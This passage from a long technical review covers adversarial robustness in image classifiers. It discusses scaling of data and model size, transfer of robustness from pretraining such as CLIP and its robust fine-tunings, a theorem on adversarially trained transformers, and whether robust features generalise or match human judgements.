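| Large | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
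| Huge | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

On ordinary ImageNet, moving from the large to the huge transformer added 0.2 points and more than tripled the computation. On the larger collection, with longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. As on CIFAR-10, more parameters helped little without more data. New pictures also helped when the amount of training stayed the same (fourth row).

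The team's largest network, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%, from a network with 197 million parameters, and the new network took about 12 times as much computation to train. It also resisted kinds of attack not used in its training. Against attacks that limit the total Euclidean change to an image, it scored 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained against pixel-wise attacks.

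In this case the added data were broader than the task. ImageNet-21K has about 19,000 classes, and the web collections cover anything people photograph and describe. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the richness and diversity of the data. But a collection of 1.3 billion pictures must also contain many more pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes than ImageNet does, which could also explain the improvement. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. That would take a comparison with an equally large collection limited to those classes.

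Work with generated pictures suggests that web collections may not be essential. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack by increasing both model size and the amount of synthetic data. They first had to overcome a training problem in which the loss oscillated and the network then overfitted to the attacks. Bunzel's survey includes neither this result nor the 71.0% among its ImageNet leaders, so the leaderboard understates what larger training runs have achieved.

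### Ten billion parameters or 200 million?

All of these networks are much smaller than the 10 to 100 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke guessed a good robust ImageNet model would need. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong models, which they chose in order to compare the models' judgements with people's:

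| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |

The scores come from AutoAttack on 1,000 images, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. On a different set of 5,000 images, Wang and colleagues list Swin-L at 59.6% and ConvNeXt-L at 58.5%.

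Robust accuracy rises with size in this table, but the models also differ in design and training. ResNet-101, for example, had a shorter training schedule than the other three. Wang and colleagues list fairer pairs, in which the same team trained two sizes of one design on the same data. Swin and ConvNeXt each gained about 3 points when their parameters roughly doubled. Swin rose from 56.2% to 59.6% when it went from 88 to 197 million parameters, and ConvNeXt rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with a similar increase.

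These four models do not refute the estimate, even though the smallest has fewer than 50 million parameters, compared with the estimate's 10 billion. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate is for a network that fits its training data both closely and smoothly. The four models still misclassify between 38% and 58% of test images under a fairly small attack, so none is clearly the "good robust model" that the estimate is about.

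The estimate also depends on the number of training images. Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million, while these models trained on 1.28 million. With the smaller number, the same calculation gives about 0.9 to 9 billion parameters, which is closer to the size of existing networks but still more than any of the four models has.

For the 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B, the law of robustness gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 9 trillion parameters. Yet the network trained on them had only a billion parameters and was far more robust than the four in the table. Training used each image about four times, probably too few for the network to memorise many wrong captions, and the law applies only to models that fit such label noise. Adding images raised the theoretical requirement a thousandfold but made a usable robust classifier easier to train, so the estimate is a poor guide to how large one has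 to be.

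## Broad pretraining: whether a narrow task can borrow robustness

Few developers of narrow services have a billion images, or the computing power to generate attacks on all of them during training. The usual shortcut is pretraining, in which a large organisation trains a model on broad data and the developer adapts it to one task with a little extra training. If the adapted model inherited robustness from the pretrained one, a narrow service could be robust with little data or computing power of its own, although it would depend on a general model.

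An early positive result came from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a network on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the pictures shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with five passes of adversarial training. They tested it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
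|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining added 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy hardly changed. An attack stronger than PGD would probably lower all the robust scores somewhat.

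However, Hendrycks and colleagues made the pretraining adversarial too, by attacking the ImageNet pictures. They report that pretraining provided substantial robustness only when the attacker pushed pictures away from the right class in whatever direction worked best. Pretraining without an attacker did not provide it, nor did pretraining against an attacker that pushed each picture towards one chosen wrong class.

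The benefit did not depend on extra images of the CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks. When the team removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. This seems to conflict with the finding by Uesato's team that irrelevant images can do harm. Labeling probably explains the difference. Uesato's method gave every added image one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, so a guitar might be labeled a truck, whereas ImageNet has separate labels for guitars.

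Hendrycks and colleagues also froze the pretrained network and adversarially trained only its last layer. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than for networks trained entirely on those datasets. Features that resist attacks on one set of images can therefore resist attacks on another. But ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of the images helped or only their number.

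### CLIP before and after adversarial training

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, is a better test of what breadth does on its own, because OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures without adversarial training. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task.

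*Robust CLIP* (2024) tests CLIP on ImageNet and 13 other image datasets, using two of the attacks from AutoAttack. CLIP's clean accuracy was 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% on the others. At a budget of 2/255, half the usual one for ImageNet, its robust accuracy was at most 0.1% on every dataset.

Researchers have developed two main ways to repair CLIP, both of which adversarially fine-tune the image encoder on ImageNet. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with the names of their ImageNet classes. FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP*, uses no labels. It trains the encoder φ to give an attacked picture z nearly the same embedding as the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean picture x:

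$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert \phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Either method takes two passes over ImageNet, which cost about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. With a budget of 4/255 in both training and testing, the results were:

| Image encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | Other 13 datasets, clean | Other 13 datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
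| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Brief adversarial training thus gave CLIP much of the robustness that pretraining on 400 million varied pictures had not. It also made the model less general. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, FARE lowered clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. TeCoA's fine-tuning uses only the names of ImageNet classes as text, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes TeCoA as generalising poorly beyond its fine-tuning data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that robustness transfers better, and clean accuracy falls less, when the fine-tuning data and objective resemble those of CLIP's pretraining.

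### Attacking the model throughout its pretraining

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, combined broad data with an attacker from the start. They trained the image encoder of a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked pictures from the 1.3 billion in DataComp-1B. They then compared the models at 4/255, using 1,000 random pictures from each dataset:

| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | Car models, robust | CIFAR-10 robust | Satellite photos, robust |
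|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 6.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 12.7% | 27.2% | 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 88.0% | 68.0% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP kept almost all of the original's clean accuracy on ImageNet and was far more robust on most datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the fine-tuned models, uses higher-resolution images and was trained on different data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet, which has few images that would help distinguish car models.

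ΔCLIP's 60.0% on ImageNet is about the same as the score of Swin-L, which was adversarially trained on ImageNet. ΔCLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but its broader training would add no robustness for someone who only wanted an ImageNet classifier. The advantage of the broader training is that the same model is also robust on cars, flowers and pets. It seems that adversarial training makes a model resist worst-case changes, and that the variety of the images attacked during training determines how many tasks this resistance extends to. Even training on 1.3 billion images did not make ΔCLIP robust on satellite photographs, where it did worse under attack than guessing among the ten classes.

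Robustness in an encoder can also carry over to a larger system. LLaVA combines an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. With the original CLIP, its accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 71.5% to 0.3% under attack. With ΔCLIP it fell from 74.8% to 59.6%, although the rest of the system had no adversarial training. Adding such training raised accuracy under attack to 64.9%, but attempting the same with a LLaVA built on the original CLIP made the model break down completely.

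### Altered pictures without an optimised attack

Models with broad standard pretraining look much more robust when nobody searches for the most harmful change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests fell into six categories:

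- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- partly transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture, as in some CAPTCHA puzzles
- a second, more adjustable family of such patterns
- manipulations involving objects from another image collection
- common corruptions, such as noise and blur
- artistic versions of the objects.

These changes can be large and easy to see, but none of them uses the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over the six categories and fitted one line against the logarithm of the number of training images and another against the logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in images was associated with an ASR 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with an ASR 13.4 points lower.

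But the larger models had usually also trained on more images, so these two trends overlap. A joint fit separates them:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

In a fit across 36 models, ten times the data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a point when model size is fixed. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2, trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest average success rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did no better. Because the 36 models also differ in design and training method, the fit describes a pattern among existing models and doesn't show what enlarging any one of them would do.

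These trends are also weak evidence about worst-case attacks. One of the 36 models is the version of CLIP tested in *Robust CLIP*, where gradient attacks on it succeeded every time. In Zimmerli's tests, attacks on CLIP and similar models succeeded 27.9% of the time on average, compared with 34.3% for models trained on labelled pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to check whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

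Training on the expected alteration can also make up for small size and narrow data. The team fine-tuned ResNet50, a network with 25.6 million parameters, for three passes over ImageNet with a geometric pattern on half the pictures. The fine-tuned ResNet50 and a mid-sized DINOv2 came closest to the accuracy of six human participants on patterned pictures from ten easily distinguished classes. The fine-tuned networks handled patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles but failed on new colours.

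### A theorem on pretraining with and without an attacker

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that training on a broad range of tasks cannot replace adversarial training for a family of artificial tasks. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified form of the network used in language models. It uses in-context learning, which means it receives N labelled examples of a task followed by a new input, and predicts that input's label without changing its parameters.

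Each task has two Gaussian clusters, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, but now the directions can differ in how much they reveal about the class and in how noisy they are. An input x with label y = ±1 is

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The signal μ and the noise Σ are the same in every task, but the rotation U is random and differs from task to task, so the model has to infer from the examples in which direction the clusters lie. The examples are clean, but the attacker may move the new input by up to ε√d in Euclidean distance.

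Kumano compares the transformer's robust error with the lowest that any classifier could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the task. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, a transformer with enough layers exceeds this minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

This holds for every task in the family, including new ones, so the excess vanishes as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. After standard pretraining, the excess stays at a fixed positive level even with infinitely many tasks and examples, unless all the informative directions are equally noisy.

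A small example shows why. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so the features are equally informative on clean inputs. But an attacker who can move the input by 0.5 can reverse the small feature and only halve the large one. The best rule for clean inputs weights each feature by μᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is its variance. The best rule under attack uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ increases with the attacker's budget and is about 0.21 here:

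| Rule | Weight of the large feature | Weight of the small feature | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 4 | 20 | 0.2% | 78% |
| Best under attack | 2.15 | 0.89 | 1.5% | 14% |

Standard pretraining teaches the transformer to work out the weights in the first row for whatever task it receives. More tasks and examples improve only this ability. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, the standard model's robust accuracy fell from 63.5% with 10 examples per task to 45.1% with 1,000, though it varied a lot between runs. Over the same range, the adversarially pretrained model's robust accuracy rose from 67.8% to 77.6%.

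### What robustness costs in Kumano's model

The theorem requires at least r layers, where r is the number of different noise levels among the informative directions. In the example, r is 2. With unlimited examples, a transformer with L layers can weight the features by combinations of

$$\mu,\ \Sigma\mu,\ \Sigma^2\mu,\ \ldots,\ \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$$

The best weights for clean inputs are Σ⁻¹μ, and the best under attack are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. Both are combinations of the first r terms, and neither can be written with fewer. Depth r is therefore enough for both rules, so robustness requires no extra layers. Fewer layers may be enough in practice. In a simulation with r = 10, two layers came close to the best possible robust error.

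Robustness reduces clean accuracy, as the table shows, and Kumano proved that the loss remains even with unlimited data. With 1,000 examples per task in the simulation, adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%.

Robustness can also take more examples of the new task than clean accuracy does. For high-dimensional tasks in which the attacker can cancel nearly all of the signal, one example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean error. Coming equally close to the best robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d, however many layers the transformer has. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth for a classifier trained from scratch, so pretraining on related tasks does not avoid it.

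The new tasks in the theorem are only rotations of the old ones, with the same signal and noise. An earlier paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki covered a narrower case, with a single layer and two sizes of feature, and bounded only the average margin under attack. Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on photographs. Each task was to distinguish two classes absent from pretraining, given 50 examples of each. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell by about 10 points. The attacker altered a compressed description of each picture instead of its pixels, so these scores aren't comparable with the ImageNet results above.

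For any single task in Kumano's family, the best robust classifier is linear and has only d weights. A developer with enough examples could train it directly. The theorem shows that one general model can provide robustness for many tasks, but it gives no reason to think that a narrow task needs such a model.

### When robust features fail on a new task

Developers often freeze a pretrained encoder and train only a linear layer on top of its features. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the robustness of the result depends on how far an attack can move the features. Let g(x) be the features of input x, let f_j be the score of class j and let W_j be the weights that produce this score. If the classifier's answer for x is y, no allowed change δ alters that answer as long as every such change satisfies

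$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

For example, if the winning class leads its only rival by 3 points and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the attacker has to move the features by more than 1.5 to change the answer. A related bound limits the increase in the classifier's average loss under attack to a multiple of the average distance the worst attacks move the features. A developer can estimate this distance from unlabelled pictures before training the classifier.

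The condition guarantees robustness where it holds, but a classifier can be robust without it. In one test, 42.2% of pictures survived the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

Nern and colleagues applied the idea to two adversarially trained encoders. They trained a linear layer for each of three new tasks: classifying outdoor scenes (Intel Image), CIFAR-10 images and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

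| Pretraining data | New task | Average shift of features under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Outdoor scenes | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outdoor scenes | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |

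The ImageNet encoder had trained on ten times as many classes as the CIFAR-100 encoder, but it lost most of its robustness on CIFAR-10 and all of it on clothing images. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of those images, which look unlike ImageNet photographs even when enlarged. The comparison is rough because the two encoders come from different teams. Still, training on many classes did not keep the ImageNet encoder robust when the kind of image changed, and its clean accuracy did not reveal this loss.

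Retraining the whole network can raise or lower robust accuracy. For the ImageNet encoder on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 16% to 38.4%. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on the same task, it raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%.

### Borrowed weaknesses

A service that uses a public encoder can also inherit its weaknesses. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download such an encoder and use it to make pictures that fool any system built on it, even after fine-tuning. An experiment in *Robust CLIP* shows that this can work. The team made adversarial pictures for OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP with a language model, and gave them to LLaVA, which uses the same image encoder with a different language model. LLaVA's score for describing pictures, normally about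 115, fell to 25.5. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same pictures.

A developer may be able to add adversarial training without retraining the borrowed model. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) put a separate network in front of an ordinary pretrained model. This network compresses and reconstructs each picture before passing it on. They train it on unlabelled pictures from the developer's own task, penalising it when an attack makes a picture's compressed form resemble those of other pictures. They report better robustness on that task, although the pretrained model never had adversarial training.

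## Robust image models: whether their features are more general

Broad pretraining did not make CLIP robust, but training for robustness on one task could still produce features that are useful for others. If robustness requires transferable features, an adversarially trained network should transfer better than a standard network with the same architecture trained on the same images.

### Features that survive an attack

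Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why there might be such a link. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the object looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = ±1, each feature has two scores:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big], \qquad \gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

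A feature is useful if ρ is positive, meaning it correlates with the correct class. It is robust if γ is also positive, meaning that correlation remains positive on average after the worst allowed change to the input. Standard training rewards every useful feature, while adversarial training discourages reliance on those that an attacker can reverse.

To show that standard networks rely on useful features that are not robust, the team built a version of CIFAR-10 in which every label looks wrong:

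1. Take a picture, for example of a dog, and pick another class by a fixed rule, such as "dogs become cats".
2. Alter the picture slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog.

A new network trained on these pictures got 43.7% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. Accuracy rose to 63.3% when the team picked the wrong class at random for each picture, because the network then no longer learned to label visible dogs as cats. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new photographs, even though people don't notice them.

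The team also tried to remove such patterns. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered pictures contained mostly features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them without any attacks had substantial robust accuracy. When the team used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

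Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two Gaussian clusters, adversarial training changes the weights in much the same way as Kumano's best rule under attack. It sharply reduces the weight of low-variance features, no matter how useful they are on clean inputs, and reduces the others much less.

The surviving features are not necessarily useful elsewhere, but *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives one reason to expect that they are. It found that images with similar features in a robust network also have similar content to a human viewer. It suggested that a network forced to ignore changes that people ignore will end up with features closer to the ones people use.

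But adversarial training may discard meaningful details. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of real objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and another task might need those features. Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

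### Twelve new tasks

The largest test of transfer comes from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained four designs of residual network on ImageNet, both in the standard way and against attackers with Euclidean budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then adapted the networks to 12 other datasets, either by freezing the network and training a new linear layer or by retraining everything. The adaptation used no attacks, and the scores are clean accuracy. For each dataset, they compared the best standard network with the best robust one:

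| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Retrained, standard | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Car models | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
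| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Bird species | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

The robust networks scored higher on every dataset when their features were frozen, though by less than a quarter of a point on the last three. Retraining the whole network shrank the average advantage from about 5 points to less than 1. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in a picture.

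The robust networks transferred well even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. A 50-layer network scored 75.8% there after standard training but 62.8% after training against a budget of 3. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. When they trained six other designs against the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the new tasks.

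These scores don't measure robustness on the new tasks. Robustness can disappear even when the features transfer well, as it did for the ImageNet encoder that Nern's team tested on CIFAR-10.

### Blurred pictures and wide networks

Salman and colleagues chose the attack strength separately for each dataset. Strengths of 1 to 3 worked best for the two CIFAR datasets, while most of the others did better with strengths about ten times smaller, so no single robust network was best on every dataset. The team used separate training runs to choose the strength and to measure the result, so the gains are not just the result of selecting lucky runs.

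Much of this variation comes from image resolution. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the team had to enlarge them to 224 pixels for networks trained on ImageNet. To put all the datasets on the same footing, they shrank every picture to 32 pixels and enlarged it again. These are results for the frozen 50-layer network:

| New task | Original pictures, standard | Original pictures, budget 3 | Shrunken pictures, standard | Shrunken pictures, budget 3 |
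|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 79.4% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Scenes | 54.7% | 49.3% | 23.6% | 33.9% |

The network trained against a budget of 3 did worse than the standard one on nine of the 12 datasets with the original pictures, but better on all 12 with the shrunken pictures.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the cause is the size of the details that separate the classes. Enlarging a small picture turns each pixel into a block of about 49 pixels, so any difference between two classes becomes large compared with the changes an attacker is allowed to make. At full resolution, telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on details that a network learns to ignore under strong adversarial training. They call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the 21-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes partly from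 coping better with blurred pictures rather than from having broader features.

The experiment also bears on the claim about size. Salman and colleagues found that widening a robust network kept improving its transfer, while standard networks levelled off or got worse. On CIFAR-100 with frozen features, robust networks of normal, double and quadruple width, trained against a budget of 3, scored 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1%. Standard networks of the same widths scored 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7%.

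However, the widest network supplied most of the best robust scores, and its standard version may be an unusually poor baseline. Training it against attacks with a budget of 0.01, which barely alter a picture, raised its CIFAR-100 score from 57.7% to 72.9%. Such weak attacks are unlikely to explain a 15-point jump, since the same budget changed the scores of the two narrower networks by about 2 points at most. For the network of normal width, the best robust version beat the standard one by less than a point, or not at all, on six of the 12 datasets.

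### Less training data and more attention to shape

Robust features help most when the new task has few training images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) started with one standard and three adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They fine-tuned 14,400 copies on six datasets, varying the number of training images and how much of the network they retrained. The best robust network beat the standard one on all six datasets and learned faster.

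The advantage was largest on SVHN (house numbers) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Utrera and colleagues describe these as the datasets least like ImageNet, which would suggest that robust features are useful for a wider range of pictures. But the pictures in both datasets are at most 32 pixels wide, so resolution may explain part of this result.

Their other tests suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, the standard network scored 11.4% and the robust one 20.1%. After fine-tuning on such pictures, they scored 36.1% and 64.2%. The robust network also did better on blurred or lower-resolution pictures. Outlines and large shapes are useful for many visual tasks, which would explain why robust features transfer even if the robust network has learned no more about the objects than the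 standard one.

### Whether robust networks learn the same features

If networks with different designs all learned the same features when made robust, those features might reflect something basic about images. This is hard to test because different features often occur together in photographs. A network that detects dog fur and one that detects dog ears respond to the same pictures, so they appear more alike than they are.

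Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, used image inversion to separate such features. They altered an unrelated picture until one network responded to it as it did to a target photograph, which added to the picture only the features that network uses. They then checked whether a second network also responded similarly to both pictures. Networks of different designs had less in common than earlier measures suggested, but adversarial training made them more similar. They concluded that robust networks tend toward "a universal set of representations".

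Other comparisons found similar results. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using labels, contrastive learning (which matches different versions of the same picture), or a form of contrastive learning that also uses labels. After standard training, only the early layers of these networks were alike. Adversarial training made the later layers more similar too. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarial training also increased similarity between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100.

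Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) later retested this convergence with four measures of similarity in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* and found limits to it. They confirmed the trend on ImageNet, but with ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures rose clearly with robustness. The networks' answers also agreed less often as robustness increased. Training new output layers on the robust features brought the answers closer together, so the disagreement seems to arise mostly in the output layers.

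Very robust networks may also share fewer features with ordinary ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, altered pictures until one network responded to them roughly as it did to a target photograph. They then measured how similar the altered picture and the target looked to a second, standard network, where 1 means that its responses point in the same direction. These are three of the 12 networks they tested:

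| Second network | First network standard | First network trained with budget 0.1 | First network trained with budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.074 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.566 |

Springer and colleagues think that a slightly robust network keeps features that every ordinary network uses, while a very robust one ignores many of them. This seems to conflict with *a better index of similarity*, Jones's short account of the 2022 work, which reports that a network's similarity to all the others keeps rising with its robustness. The test Springer's team used may explain part of the difference. It limited the change to each pixel to 16/255, and a very robust network resists small changes by design, so the altered picture may never have come close to the target.

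Even if robust networks all learned the same features, that would not show that the features are general. Networks that all rely on outlines would resemble each other, but might still be useless for any task in which outlines don't matter.

### Pictures that make robust models disagree

Nakkiran suggested that a classifier without fragile clues has to solve the actual problem. If robust ImageNet models had done this in the way people do, they should also agree with people about strange pictures of dogs and trucks. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the four models whose size and accuracy appear above, using pictures made to split them:

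1. Pick two of the models and assign each a different class, for example "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. Use an image generator to make a batch of pictures, and score each by how confidently both models give their assigned answers.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs towards the best pictures and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The generator keeps the pictures object-like, so the search can't succeed by producing meaningless noise. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants chose between the two classes and said how sure they were, with ten judging each picture.

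On pictures designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other nine participants matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on pictures on which all ten participants agreed.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The two models being compared always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches the participant, and the average over all four models has to be 50%. A single model could still have scored much higher, but none did. In a simulation where people's judgements followed one model's preferences, that model matched them more than 85% of the time.

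Pictures chosen because models disagree about them are a demanding test, since models with very different rules can all classify ordinary photographs correctly. If two models both separated lions from race cars the way people do, it would be hard for a search to find pictures that people classify consistently but the models don't. Because the search targets each model's worst mistakes, the results don't show how often such mistakes happen with ordinary photographs.

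Reznik and colleagues therefore tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these models gave the same answer as a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. A model's agreement with participants was not clearly related to its size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy, although a sample of 17 models could reveal only a strong relationship.

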